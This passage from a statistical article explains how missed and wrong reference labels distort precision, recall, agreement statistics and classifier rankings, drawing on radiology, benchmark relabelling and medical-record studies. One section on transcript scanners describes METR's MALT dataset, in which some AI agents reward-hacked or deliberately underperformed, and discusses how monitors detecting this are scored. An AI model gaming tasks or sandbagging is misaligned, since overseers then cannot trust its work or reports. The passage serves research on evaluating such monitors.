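where P₁ and P₂ are the two miss rates and P₁₂ is the share missed both times. The Oslo figures give d = 0.22. Dividing cancers into findable and unfindable ones is a simplification, but it shows what happens to the earlier arithmetic. If a fifth of positives are out of everyone's reach and each reviewer still finds 70% overall, accepting any report gives a recall of 78.8% with two reviewers and 79.8% with three. No number of extra reviewers can raise it above 80%.

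Adjudication doesn't help with findings that every reviewer missed, because nobody disagrees about them. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three programs that look for bleeding inside the skull, using 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan, and a fully qualified radiologist had read it again within a few days. Both radiologists and all three programs called 3,517 scans negative. A radiologist re-examined the other 385, and a neuroradiologist settled any remaining doubts. They confirmed bleeding in 176.

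The programs flagged 24 of these 176 cases that the first reader had missed. The second reader had caught 16 of the 24, and both readers had missed the other eight. Most of the bleeds that people missed were very small and shallow, near the top of the brain.

The first reader also missed all eight bleeds that the second reader missed, whereas about one shared miss would be expected if the two readers' misses were independent. Small bleeds are hard for anyone to see, but some of the overlap may also come from the hospital's routine. The researchers treat the second reading as the result of double reading, so the second radiologist may have worked from the first one's report.

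Nobody adjudicated the 3,517 scans that all five had called negative. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge that these may include subtle bleeds, though they think clinically significant ones are unlikely. The second reader's measured recall was 168/176, or 95.5%, but if one in 200 of the unadjudicated scans showed a bleed, there would be about 18 more positives and true recall would be about 87%.

Another source of flags can reveal some positives that all the reviewers missed, but not those it also fails to flag. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI program flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional human check. The readers called back 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer.

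### Four precision figures for the same 40 flags

How a team adjudicates can change a classifier's score even when the classifier's output stays the same. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied tool calls, the structured requests that an AI model sends to other software, such as a request to run a test. The software around a model sometimes fails to recognise these requests. To count the unrecognised ones, Wang and Sang wrote a simple classifier that searches the model's output for text in the form of a call. They checked it on 98 outputs, 40 of which it had flagged.

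The first annotator agreed with 28 of the 40 flags, a precision of 0.700. In 11 of the other 12 cases, the annotator had read a block of code, decided that the model was answering directly, and stopped before reaching the call. In the twelfth, the annotation file had cut off the output before the call appeared.

The researchers then sought a second judgment on the 13 outputs where the annotator and classifier disagreed, showing only the disputed passage. Ten verdicts changed, all in the classifier's favour, and precision rose to 0.950. Wang and Sang later rejected this procedure because it could only increase agreement with the classifier.

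A second annotator labelled all the same outputs without seeing the earlier labels. Precision was 0.975 against that person's labels alone. A third person then judged the 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree, and disagreed with the classifier on six. Under the resulting labels, 36 of the 40 flags were correct, a precision of 0.900.

The 0.900 is the most credible of the four figures because the researchers decided in advance how to choose disputed outputs, and their method let the third person rule against the classifier. The 0.700 and the 0.975 each depend on one person's reading.

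Even so, Wang and Sang decline to call the final labels independent of the classifier. They used its verdicts to choose the 98 outputs, and a disagreement with it was enough to send an output to the third person. The other 83 outputs were not reviewed again, so their labels still contain any mistakes that both annotators shared with the classifier. The stored outputs also stopped at 4,000 characters, a limit that 10 of the 98 reached, and neither the annotators nor the classifier could see a call beyond it.

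### Why high agreement does not show high recall

Researchers often report how well reviewers agree as evidence that their labels are good. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label, but when positives are rare this is high even if they never find the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had handed out the same number of positive labels at random.

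If two reviewers each independently find 28 of the 40 positives in a set of 1,000 items, and neither marks a negative as positive, they would agree on 98.3% of items. Chance alone would give 94.6%, so their kappa is 0.69. If a second pair of reviewers both find the same 20 positives and miss the other 20, their kappa is 1. When the project counts an item as positive if either reviewer marks it, the first pair finds about 36 of the 40 positives and the second pair finds 20. A team that required a kappa of at least 0.70, the target in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, would accept the second pair and reject the first.

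Kappa can also be low when reviewers mostly agree. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts judge each of 114 sections, and the experts agreed on 81% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was only 0.05, because the experts judged most sections to be wrong and would have agreed on about 80% by chance alone.

Combining labels can help even when kappa is low. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulates two coders who each have an 80% chance of labelling any document correctly. On 100 documents, their kappa was 0.32. When a third, equally good coder settled their disagreements, recall rose from 0.74 for the first coder alone to 0.87, and precision rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

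A low kappa is most useful as a warning to investigate. Wang and Sang's two annotators had a kappa of 0.74 overall but 0.97 on the 62 outputs that both saw in identical form. Some outputs had text cut off, which may have caused some of the disagreement, although those outputs were also the longest.

### Items without a single right label

Careful people still disagree on some items after they have seen everything relevant, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues found with their sentence pairs. If five people split three to two on an item, a majority vote produces the same label as if all five had agreed, and a classifier that chooses the minority's label is scored as wrong.

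The alternative is to keep the distribution of judgements, often called a soft label. If three of five people find a post offensive, its label is 0.6, and developers can score a classifier on how close its estimated probability is to 0.6. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends something similar for programs that read scanned documents. If a figure is ambiguous, the label should be a set of possible values or "illegible/ambiguous", "not a fabricated single value". Evaluators would then report how many fields are ambiguous and how often a program rightly declines to answer.

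Many decisions need one answer, such as whether a clinic calls a woman back or a lawyer hands over a document. A team can still store every vote and apply a cut-off only when it has to decide, with a lower cut-off where a miss would do more harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* likewise advises keeping the original annotations alongside the adjudicated label.

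A more serious problem is that oversight, as well as ambiguity, can split a vote. Suppose three reviewers, each with a recall of 70% and independent misses, look at clear positives. All three will mark 34% of them, exactly two will mark 44%, only one will mark 19%, and all three will miss 3%. A positive marked by only one reviewer would get a soft label of 0.33, which would reward a classifier for being unsure about a clear case.

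Teams therefore need to find out why reviewers disagreed before they treat their votes as differences of opinion. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* distinguishes annotator error, ambiguous evidence, unclear labelling rules and contradictions in the document. The myeloma researchers also had a category for answers that were both correct but differed in detail. Teams can use a soft label when the evidence is ambiguous, but they need to correct an annotator's error and rewrite an unclear rule.

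## How missed labels change precision, recall and rankings

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 items are positive, and that reviewers label 140 of them as positive and no negative items. Their recall is 70%, the same as the radiologists who read the planted mammograms in the clinic. Classifier A flags 200 items, of which 180 are positive. It finds 90% of the positives that the reviewers labelled and 90% of those they missed, so the reviewers labelled 126 of those 180 items and missed 54.

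| Classifier A | Scored against the facts | Scored against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that count as correct | 180 | 126 |
| Flags that count as wrong | 20 | 74 |
| Positives not flagged | 20 | 14 |
| Precision | 90% | 63% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.75% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of negatives that a classifier flags, or 1 minus its specificity.

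The classifier's output is the same in both columns. As Foody explains in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), a wrong reference label moves an item between cells of the two-by-two table. Here 54 flagged items move from the true positives to the false positives, and six unflagged ones move from the false negatives to the true negatives. Precision drops by 27 points, while accuracy hardly changes. Of A's 74 apparent false positives, 54 were flagged correctly and 20 are real mistakes.

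### Precision

When reviewers add no wrong labels,

measured precision = P × q,

where P is the classifier's true precision and q is the share of its true finds that the reviewers labelled. For A, this is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 200 positives, 140 of which have labels, and would score 70%. A program that merely reproduced the reviewers' labels would score 100%.

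The 63% alone is not enough to tell how many of the flags are wrong, but this example has only 60 missed labels, so at most 60 of the apparent false positives can be correct. If a classifier flagged 500 items and 126 of them had labels, its true precision could be no higher than (126 + 60)/500, or 37%.

Reviewers also label some negatives as positive, which adds a second term:

measured precision = Pq + (1 − P)a,

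where a is the share of the classifier's mistakes that the reviewers also labelled positive. Suppose the reviewers in the example wrongly label 40 negatives, and four of these are among A's 20 mistakes. A's measured precision rises to 130/200, or 65%. The extra two points are credit for mistakes that the reviewers happened to share.

This credit can outweigh the loss from missed labels. Foody simulated a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity on 1,000 items, 100 of them positive. Its true precision was 0.31. The reference labels were wrong for 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. When these errors were unrelated to the classifier's, measured precision was 0.35 (a = 0.1). When the labels were wrong only on items the classifier also got wrong, measured precision was 0.65 (a = 0.5), because 90 of the classifier's 180 false alarms counted as correct.

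### Recall

Measured recall covers only the positives that have a label. True recall also depends on the rest:

true recall = r × (recall on labelled positives) + (1 − r) × (recall on missed positives),

where r is the reviewers' own recall. If the classifier finds both kinds equally often, as A does, measured recall is right no matter how many labels are missing. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, state the condition in terms of sampling: the labelled positives must be a random sample of all positives. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from the same assumption, which underlies several methods of repairing the other scores.

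Reviewers tend to miss the less conspicuous positives. If a classifier also misses those more often, its measured recall is too high. Measured recall is too low if the classifier does better on the positives that reviewers miss, for example because it is as accurate on the last page of a contract as on the first. Wrongly added labels also lower measured recall. With the 40 extra labels described above, A's measured recall drops from 90% to 130/180, or 72%, largely because A correctly does not flag 36 of those items.

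*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three outcomes with an imaginary new test that detects 80% of typhoid cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. In the example, 20% of the patients tested have typhoid.

| Reference the new test is scored against | Measured recall (true value 80%) |
|---|---|
| Blood culture, which finds half of the cases and gives no false alarms; misses unrelated to the new test's | 80% |
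| Blood culture; misses overlap with the new test's (correlation 0.4) | 96% |
| A second test that is right for 85% of the sick and 85% of the healthy; errors unrelated | 51% |

The 51% can be checked by considering 100 patients, 20 of whom have typhoid. The second test detects 17 of those 20 and wrongly flags 12 of the 80 healthy patients, for a total of 29. On average, the new test flags 13.6 of the 17 and 1.2 of the 12, which gives 14.8/29, or 51%. Most of its apparent misses are healthy people whom it correctly cleared.

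The 96% score is more worrying because people are less likely to investigate a score that looks good. The blood culture missed half of the cases in each of the first two rows, and only the overlap of errors differed. Measuring that overlap requires looking for the cases that the blood culture missed.

### How a worse classifier can come out ahead

Classifier B flags 150 of the same 10,000 items: 130 labelled positives, five missed positives and 15 negatives. The table compares B with A and with a perfect classifier. It includes F1, a common score that combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

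| | Perfect classifier | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 100% | 90% | 67.5% |
| True F1 | 100% | 90% | 77.1% |
| Measured precision | 70% | 63% | 86.7% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 90% | 92.9% |
| Measured F1 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 89.7% |

A and B have the same true precision, and A finds 45 more positives. Yet B scores higher than A on every measured metric, and its measured F1 is even higher than the perfect classifier's. The reviewers labelled 96% of the true positives B found but only 70% of those A found. B finds 93% of the positives the reviewers labelled but only 8% of those they missed. A developer could easily build such a classifier by training it on labels from the same reviewers.

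Most label errors do not reorder classifiers in this way. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) partly tests whether language models can tell how a program's running time grows with its input. When its developers corrupted up to about 15% of the labels, very few pairs of models changed places. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so the errors lower all the scores together and mostly cancel out when the models are compared. In a simulation of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a strong bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not. A and B are such an exception.

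Evidence from relabelled benchmarks is mixed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise. None of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct for 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet. But rescoring with corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

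*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found larger changes in POPE, a benchmark that tests whether AI models report objects that are not in a photograph. Two people relabelled its 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the benchmark's "yes" answers should have been "no", but only 1.7% of its "no" answers should have been "yes". After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by F1 among the 17 models tested, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

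Here wrongly added labels caused most of the distortion. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" more readily than Ovis2-4B and had received credit for matching wrong "yes" labels. Ovis2-4B had often correctly answered "no" to those questions, which lowered its measured recall. With the corrected labels, its recall rose from 86.3% to 95.3%, while its precision barely changed. The top ten models had originally been within about 1.3 points of each other, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. Neuhaus and Hein also removed questions with no clear answer, which contributed to the changes.

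As classifiers improve, faulty labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, of which 11.1% have a wrong label according to a careful relabelling. All 66 disagreed with the label on the same 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and the other 39% were real classifier mistakes.

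### DocRED before and after relabelling

*Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2022) measured how missed labels affect precision and recall in real data. It used DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles labeled with relations between the people, places and things they mention, such as an actor being in the cast of a television series. DocRED's annotators had revised a list of relations suggested by software, and rarely added any that the list lacked. Two experts reread 96 of the articles, checked every pair of names and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their completed set had 3,308 relations, compared with 1,214 in the original labels.

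The researchers scored five programs against both sets. All five had learned from DocRED's original labels. The results for ATLOP, one of the strongest programs at the time, were:

| ATLOP | Original labels | Completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 66.3% | 90.3% |
| Recall | 59.1% | 29.5% |
| F1 | 62.5% | 44.5% |

These percentages imply that ATLOP reported about 1,080 relations. About 717 of them were in the original labels and 977 were in the completed set, so around 260 of its 365 apparent false positives were correct. The original labels included 717/977, or 73%, of its correct relations. Multiplying its precision on the completed set, 0.903, by 0.73 gives the measured precision of 66%.

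Recall fell because ATLOP had found 59% of the originally labelled relations but only about 12% of the 2,094 missing ones. ATLOP resembles classifier B in this respect. The original annotators had labelled only 37% of all relations, so a perfect program would have scored 37% precision against their labels, well below ATLOP's.

Training explains at least part of this pattern. Developers usually treat every unlabelled pair of names as an example of "no relation", so a program is penalised during training whenever it reports a relation that the annotators missed. DocRED's annotators missed less common types of relation more often, and the programs learned to do the same. They were almost twice as likely to find a relation if its type was widely used in Wikidata, the database behind many of the suggestions. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues retrained one program so that its only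 negative examples were suggestions the annotators had explicitly rejected. Less common relations then made up a larger share of the relations it correctly found.

The completed labels are not perfect either. The two experts had a kappa of 0.68 before their discussions, so some of the added relations may be matters of judgement. The researchers also kept all the original labels as correct, so a program that repeated the original annotators' wrong additions would still get credit. But a separate relabelling suggests that a similar number of relations were missing. In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) added missed relations to 4,053 articles. According to *Relation as a Prior* (2025), their development set has 34.6 relations per article, compared with 12.3 in the original. The 96 articles that Huang and colleagues studied had 34.5 per article after relabelling and 12.6 before.

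The five programs' ranking by F1 hardly changed. DocuNet fell from first place to third, but the top three were within one point of each other under both sets of labels. All five were trained on the same incomplete labels and tended to miss similar cases, so comparing them could not reveal the problem. A program trained on more complete labels would have looked worse on the original ones.

For the same reason, a team that cleans only its training labels may see no improvement. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which apps Google will remove from its store. Removing suspect training labels never raised the score. One reason was that the test labels contained the same kinds of error, so some correct predictions would still have counted as mistakes. Another was that the labels flagged by all three error-detection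 methods made up less than 1% of the data, too few to affect the overall score much. Tan and colleagues filled in missing labels in both the training and test sets, and F1 rose by about 13 points. Better learning and fairer scoring both contributed to that gain, but the result doesn't show how much each added.

### False positive rates for transcript scanners

Teams that search AI agent transcripts for bad behaviour often choose a scanner by its false positive rate, because this determines how many harmless transcripts somebody has to read. If m is the share of positives among the items labelled negative, then

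measured false positive rate = (1 − m) × (true false positive rate) + m × (recall on the missed positives).

Jain and colleagues give this formula for the case where the classifier's recall is the same on missed and labelled positives. For A, m is 60/9,860, or 0.6%, which is enough to raise the rate from 0.2% to 0.75%.

Missed labels can have a large effect in practice. In October 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some of the agents cheated or deliberately underperformed. Reviewers checked 2,690 of the transcripts and confirmed that 1,014 were benign. The other 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign because METR neither noticed nor induced any bad behaviour in them, but nobody checked them thoroughly. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign labels are wrong.

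If every mislabelled run contained the behaviour sought, a perfect scanner would flag about 494 of the 8,229 runs and have a measured false positive rate of 6%. METR estimated that its staff could handle a rate of around 5% during an evaluation, so a team that applied that limit to scores on these runs would reject a perfect scanner. METR's best scanner for reward hacking (exploiting a task in ways its designers did not intend) caught 87% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%. By the formula, its measured false positive rate on the unreviewed runs would be about 9.9%.

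The 6% is an upper limit for any one behaviour, since a mislabelled run may contain something that a given scanner is not meant to detect. Which labels count as reward hacking also matters. When METR tested its scanners, it counted MALT's labels for bypassing constraints and ignoring the task's instructions. *RH-Detect* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses MALT, also counts sabotage and hardcoded solutions.

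METR avoided the problem by scoring scanners only on the reviewed runs. But measured recall can still be wrong even when the negatives have been reviewed. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so cases that these methods would all miss are probably under-represented. A scanner that relies on similar clues may have lower recall on those cases than on the labelled ones.

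Small errors matter when a scanner's false positive rate is close to the limit. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that the monitor in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 had a false positive rate of 4.6% on a set of 789 runs, 18 of which contained reward hacking. About three more false positives would raise the rate to 5%.

### Choosing a threshold

Missed labels often do little harm to a classifier's ordering of items from most to least likely to be positive. Jain and colleagues note that in many practical situations, the best ordering is the same whether a classifier learns to separate positives from negatives or labelled items from unlabelled ones. AUC, which measures how well a classifier orders items, is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Under the same assumptions as before, it changes little when few positives are missing:

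measured AUC = (1 − m) × (true AUC) + m/2.

In the 10,000-item example, a perfect classifier's AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.997, while its measured precision would be 70%.

Missed labels do damage when a developer uses measured scores to set the threshold. Suppose a team wants at least 80% precision. Classifier A already has 90%, but if reviewers have labelled only 70% of its true finds at every threshold, its measured precision can never exceed 70%. Raising the threshold would discard true finds without reaching the target.

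Choosing the threshold with the highest measured F1 can also make a classifier too strict. Suppose a higher threshold reduces A's flags to 160, all positive and 112 of them labelled. Its true F1 falls from 90% to 88.9%, while its measured F1 rises slightly, from 74.1% to 74.7%. The difference is small here but can be larger when reviewers have missed more positives.

A limit on the false positive rate has a similar effect. In the worst case described above, a perfect scanner would have to leave 83 of the 494 positives unflagged to get a measured rate of 5% on MALT's unreviewed runs, even though it never raised a false alarm.

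Overcorrecting for missed labels is just as harmful. If a team believes that reviewers labelled 70% of the items a classifier correctly flagged, it will adjust a measured precision of 63% to 90%. If the reviewers actually labelled 95% of them, true precision is only 66%, and a third of the flags are wrong instead of a tenth. The team might then keep a threshold that is far too low.

### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

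Many researchers believe that a machine cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of a well-known textbook. In 2015, for example, one team paid for a new set of word-similarity judgements partly because programs had reached the level of human agreement on the existing ones, and the team thought this left no room for improvement.

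Richie and colleagues tested the claim with two simulated annotators whose choices were partly random. Both annotators labelled 100 test items, and a simple model learned from 1,000 other items, half labelled by each annotator. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average against them was 0.67. Each annotator sometimes chose the less likely label by chance. The model had learned which label was more likely and always chose it, so it agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other.

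The researchers then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, whether the model's choices were partly random and whether it lacked information that the annotators used. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. It usually failed when it lacked important information and its choices were partly random. Larger differences between the annotators' standards increased its advantage, because the model learned a compromise between them.

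Boguslav and Cohen had already identified 20 real systems, in six papers, that exceeded human agreement. Richie and colleagues suggest that the belief that systems can't do this survived partly because it makes developers' systems look as good as possible once they match human agreement. Agreement also predicts performance to some extent. In the first simulation, models did better when the annotators happened to agree more.

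The 10,000-item example gives the same result without any randomness in how the classifier learns. Suppose a second reviewer also labels 140 of the 200 positives, and the two reviewers' misses are independent. Both would label 98 of the same positives, so scoring one reviewer against the other gives an F1 of 70%. Against either reviewer's labels, classifier A would score 74.1% and a perfect classifier 82.4%.

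However, a classifier can exceed human agreement without being better than a person. B's F1 against the first set of labels is 89.7%, also far above the 70% human agreement, but B finds only 67.5% of the positives, fewer than either reviewer. B also makes 15 wrong flags out of 150, while neither reviewer labelled any negatives as positive.

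## What second checks of apparent false positives have found

In the studies below, the share of apparent false positives that turned out to be correct ranges from about 3% to nearly 90%. The reliability of each figure depends on who did the second check, whether they knew the earlier verdicts, and which items they saw.

### Movements in autism videos

The video study by Barami and colleagues has one of the most careful designs. Students trained by a clinician first watched assessments about 40 minutes long and marked the start and end of each repetitive movement. The team then ran the classifier on recordings of 21 children who were not in the training data. Measured recall was 88%, but measured precision was only 37%.

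The team took 1,456 short segments from these recordings, in equal numbers from the four cells of the two-by-two table. Two co-authors judged every segment independently, without knowing the earlier label or the classifier's output. They found a movement in 51% of the apparent false positives. They found none in 9.8% of the apparent misses, so the first annotators had also labeled some movements that weren't there.

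Of every 100 flags, 36.6 matched a label and 63.4 did not. If 51% of the unmatched flags were correct, precision should be 36.6 + 0.51 × 63.4, or about 69%, which is close to the 66.8% the study reports. The new annotators may have rejected a few movements on which the classifier and the first annotators had agreed. Rejecting about 6% of them would explain the difference. The difference could also arise because the study calculates precision by video frame, while the 51% is a share of segments.

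Anyone who copies this design has to weight the results, because apparent misses are overrepresented in the sample. They made up half of the sample's unflagged segments, and 90% of them did contain a movement, so at most 55% of those unflagged segments were free of movement. The study's figure of 99% can only apply to recordings in their natural proportions.

A segment counted as positive if either annotator saw a movement in it. The two agreed on 90% of segments, so about 146 were counted as positive because only one annotator saw a movement. If these were spread evenly over the four cells, both annotators confirmed only about 41% of the apparent false positives, and requiring both to see a movement would give a precision of about 59%. The confirmed share would be lower if the segments they disagreed on were mostly apparent false positives, which seems likely.

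The second annotators also had an easier task. They watched short clips, roughly 60% of which contained a movement, while the first annotators had searched whole recordings in which movements took up 3.5% of the time. This helps explain why the second annotators saw movements that the first had missed, but it may have made them more willing to accept doubtful ones. A third of the classifier's flags were wrong even with the corrected labels.

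### Text and images

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked the labels of 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether a program can tell if a text agrees with its source. Four language models judged every example under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. Where the average disagreed with the label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing the label or the models' verdict. They saw the examples in shuffled order, then discussed the ones on which they differed.

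| Dataset | Models and label disagreed | Label wrong | Wrong, as a share of disagreements | Wrong, as a share of all 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% | 6.2% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 46% | 13.1% |

One source passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The text to check, "She is the nominee in 2016", was originally labeled inconsistent with the source.

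These disagreements run in both directions, so the table covers wrongly added labels as well as missed ones. The authors upheld the original label in 98 of the 182 cases. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. Both were in the group of models whose disagreements with the original labels triggered the check. Nobody re-examined the examples on which that group agreed with the label, which tends to inflate its members' scores. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, which was not in the group, also rose, from 74% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had trained on other examples with the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%. Its rank by AUC dropped from second to eighth of nine, probably because it had learned some of the labels' errors.

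The choice of second reviewer made a great difference. The two authors had a kappa of 0.49 before their discussions and 0.85 afterwards, so many of their rulings were not obvious. The team also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the examples, with three workers per example. The workers' kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance, so they could not have settled the disputed labels.

*Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of disasters and accidents that crowd workers had labelled. Two AI models wrote captions for 100,000 of the photographs. A third model, which saw only the captions, decided whether each one described a given type of incident. Scored against the labels, the smaller captioning model had a precision of 77.6% and a recall of 46.0%.

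The researchers then looked through the disagreements themselves. They found photographs that clearly showed a bicycle accident but had no such label, which was an oversight. They also found two similar pictures of small, contained outdoor fires, one labelled "on fire" and the other not, because the labelling rule was unclear.

Examples like these prove that missed labels exist but not that they are common. The paper calls the affected share of errors "non-quantifiable", but re-examining a random sample of 200 of the 9,859 apparent false positives would estimate it to within about 7 percentage points.

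The captioning models' true recall is below the measured 46% if their captions left out many of the incidents that the annotators had missed. Giano and colleagues nonetheless treat the measured scores, including recall, as a lower bound on the models' true performance. The models also made plain mistakes, such as describing a crashed aircraft as a half-sunken boat. The review of ImageNet mistakes by Vasudevan and colleagues is better evidence about images because the panel examined every disagreement.

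### Medical records

In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026), a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each checked 100 doctors' notes for 17 kinds of symptom or sign, such as weakness, pain or falls. They disagreed in 165 of the 1,700 cases. The neurologist then settled those, siding with the student in 72.

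The language model GPT-5.2 answered the same questions. Compared with the human-reviewed labels, its answers included 83 apparent false positives and 22 apparent misses. For each apparent false positive, the team read the passage the model had quoted in support and the surrounding note. They judged the model's answer likely to be valid in 45 of the 83 cases (54%). In the rest, the model made mistakes such as overlooking a "no", treating an old symptom as current, or inferring a symptom from a drug the patient was taking.

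The 54% is close to the autism study's 51%, but the evidence is weaker. The reviewers knew the model had reported the symptom and saw the passage it quoted as evidence. A quoted passage makes an overlooked symptom easy to find, but it can also make a weak case look stronger than it would in the full note. Nobody reviewed the 22 apparent misses, because the model quotes nothing for a symptom it does not report. The adjudicator had also been one of the two annotators, so the same person's habits influenced the labels at both stages.

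Still, the neurologist changed 44% of the disputed answers on a second look, which suggests that oversights were common and that there were probably others nobody disputed. Hier and colleagues left their published scores unchanged and used the review only to explain the model's errors.

A second review can remove positives as well as add them. *The accuracy of fully-automated algorithms* (Karmefors Idvall, Tanushi and colleagues, 2024) tested two sets of rules for finding bloodstream infections caused by a central venous catheter, a tube inserted into a large vein. Three trained reviewers, blind to the rules' output, read the records of a random sample of admissions to a Stockholm hospital. They found 51 infections among 4,326 possible episodes in patients with a positive blood culture.

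The simpler set of rules, which used only laboratory results, flagged 49 episodes, and 45 of these were among the 51. The researchers then looked for the cause of each disagreement:

| Laboratory rules | Before correction | Reference label wrong | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent false positives | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Apparent misses | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Infections in the reference labels | 51 | | 50 |
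| Precision | 92% | | 96% |
| Recall | 88% | | 94% |

The reviewers had missed two infections and wrongly recorded three. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so a hospital that only counted infections would hardly have noticed them. Results were similar under the other set of rules, which also required symptoms for some infections, with wrong labels in two of three apparent false positives and three of seven apparent misses.

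These numbers are very small, and the second check almost certainly wasn't blind, because finding the cause of a disagreement requires looking at what the rules did. It also left out the 4,271 episodes that neither the reviewers nor the laboratory rules had classified as an infection. But the first reviewers were blind and applied an official definition based largely on laboratory findings. With criteria that explicit, it's not surprising that the check found only a few errors.

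### A label narrower than the question

A flag and a label can disagree and both be right if they are based on different definitions. In the Parkinson's project described earlier, the annotators' rule for walking excluded movements that the classifier was meant to detect. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) reports the same problem with language models that check answers for factual errors.

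In one study, researchers altered one fact in each set of source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to a 35% rise. Three language models answered questions from the altered passages, then judged each answer against the original passages and flagged any factual error. The reference label recorded only whether the answer had adopted the planted error. Another run of a language model had assigned these labels, so human fatigue did not cause the mismatch between what the judges flagged and what the labels recorded.

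The 209 flags on answers without the planted error counted as false positives. One person reviewed 25 of them and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained a different real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for instance, avoided the planted error about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but claimed, without support from any source, that the commission's recent changes had affected lease accounting.

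With only 25 cases, a false alarm rate of up to about 12% is still possible. The 25 also don't represent all 209, because the reviewer's queue took limited numbers from each type of answer. A more lenient reviewer would have counted fewer answers as errors. In 176 of the 209 cases, the answer had declined to give a figure or fact, or had reported that the evidence conflicted. That may have been reasonable given the altered passages, but it was wrong for the originals, which did contain the answer.

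The judges' measured precision, about 84% over all their verdicts, is therefore a poor measure of how often they were right. A better measure would need labels that record every error in an answer. But for a user who cares only about the planted error, most of the 22 flags would still be false alarms.

### Flags that were mostly wrong

In other studies, second checks have mostly confirmed the labels. In *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on routine hospital data from Poland to detect a rare blood cancer that doctors often diagnose late. They used 67 patients with a confirmed diagnosis and 110,000 whose records did not mention the disease. Doctors had never tested most of the 110,000, so there was good reason to expect undiagnosed cases among them. The best classifier found 46%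 of the known patients, with a precision of 14.7%.

The team judged 139 of the apparent false positives "highly likely" to be undiagnosed cases because their blood results were much like those of the known patients. But this similarity isn't independent evidence that they have the disease, because the classifier flagged them on the basis of those same blood results.

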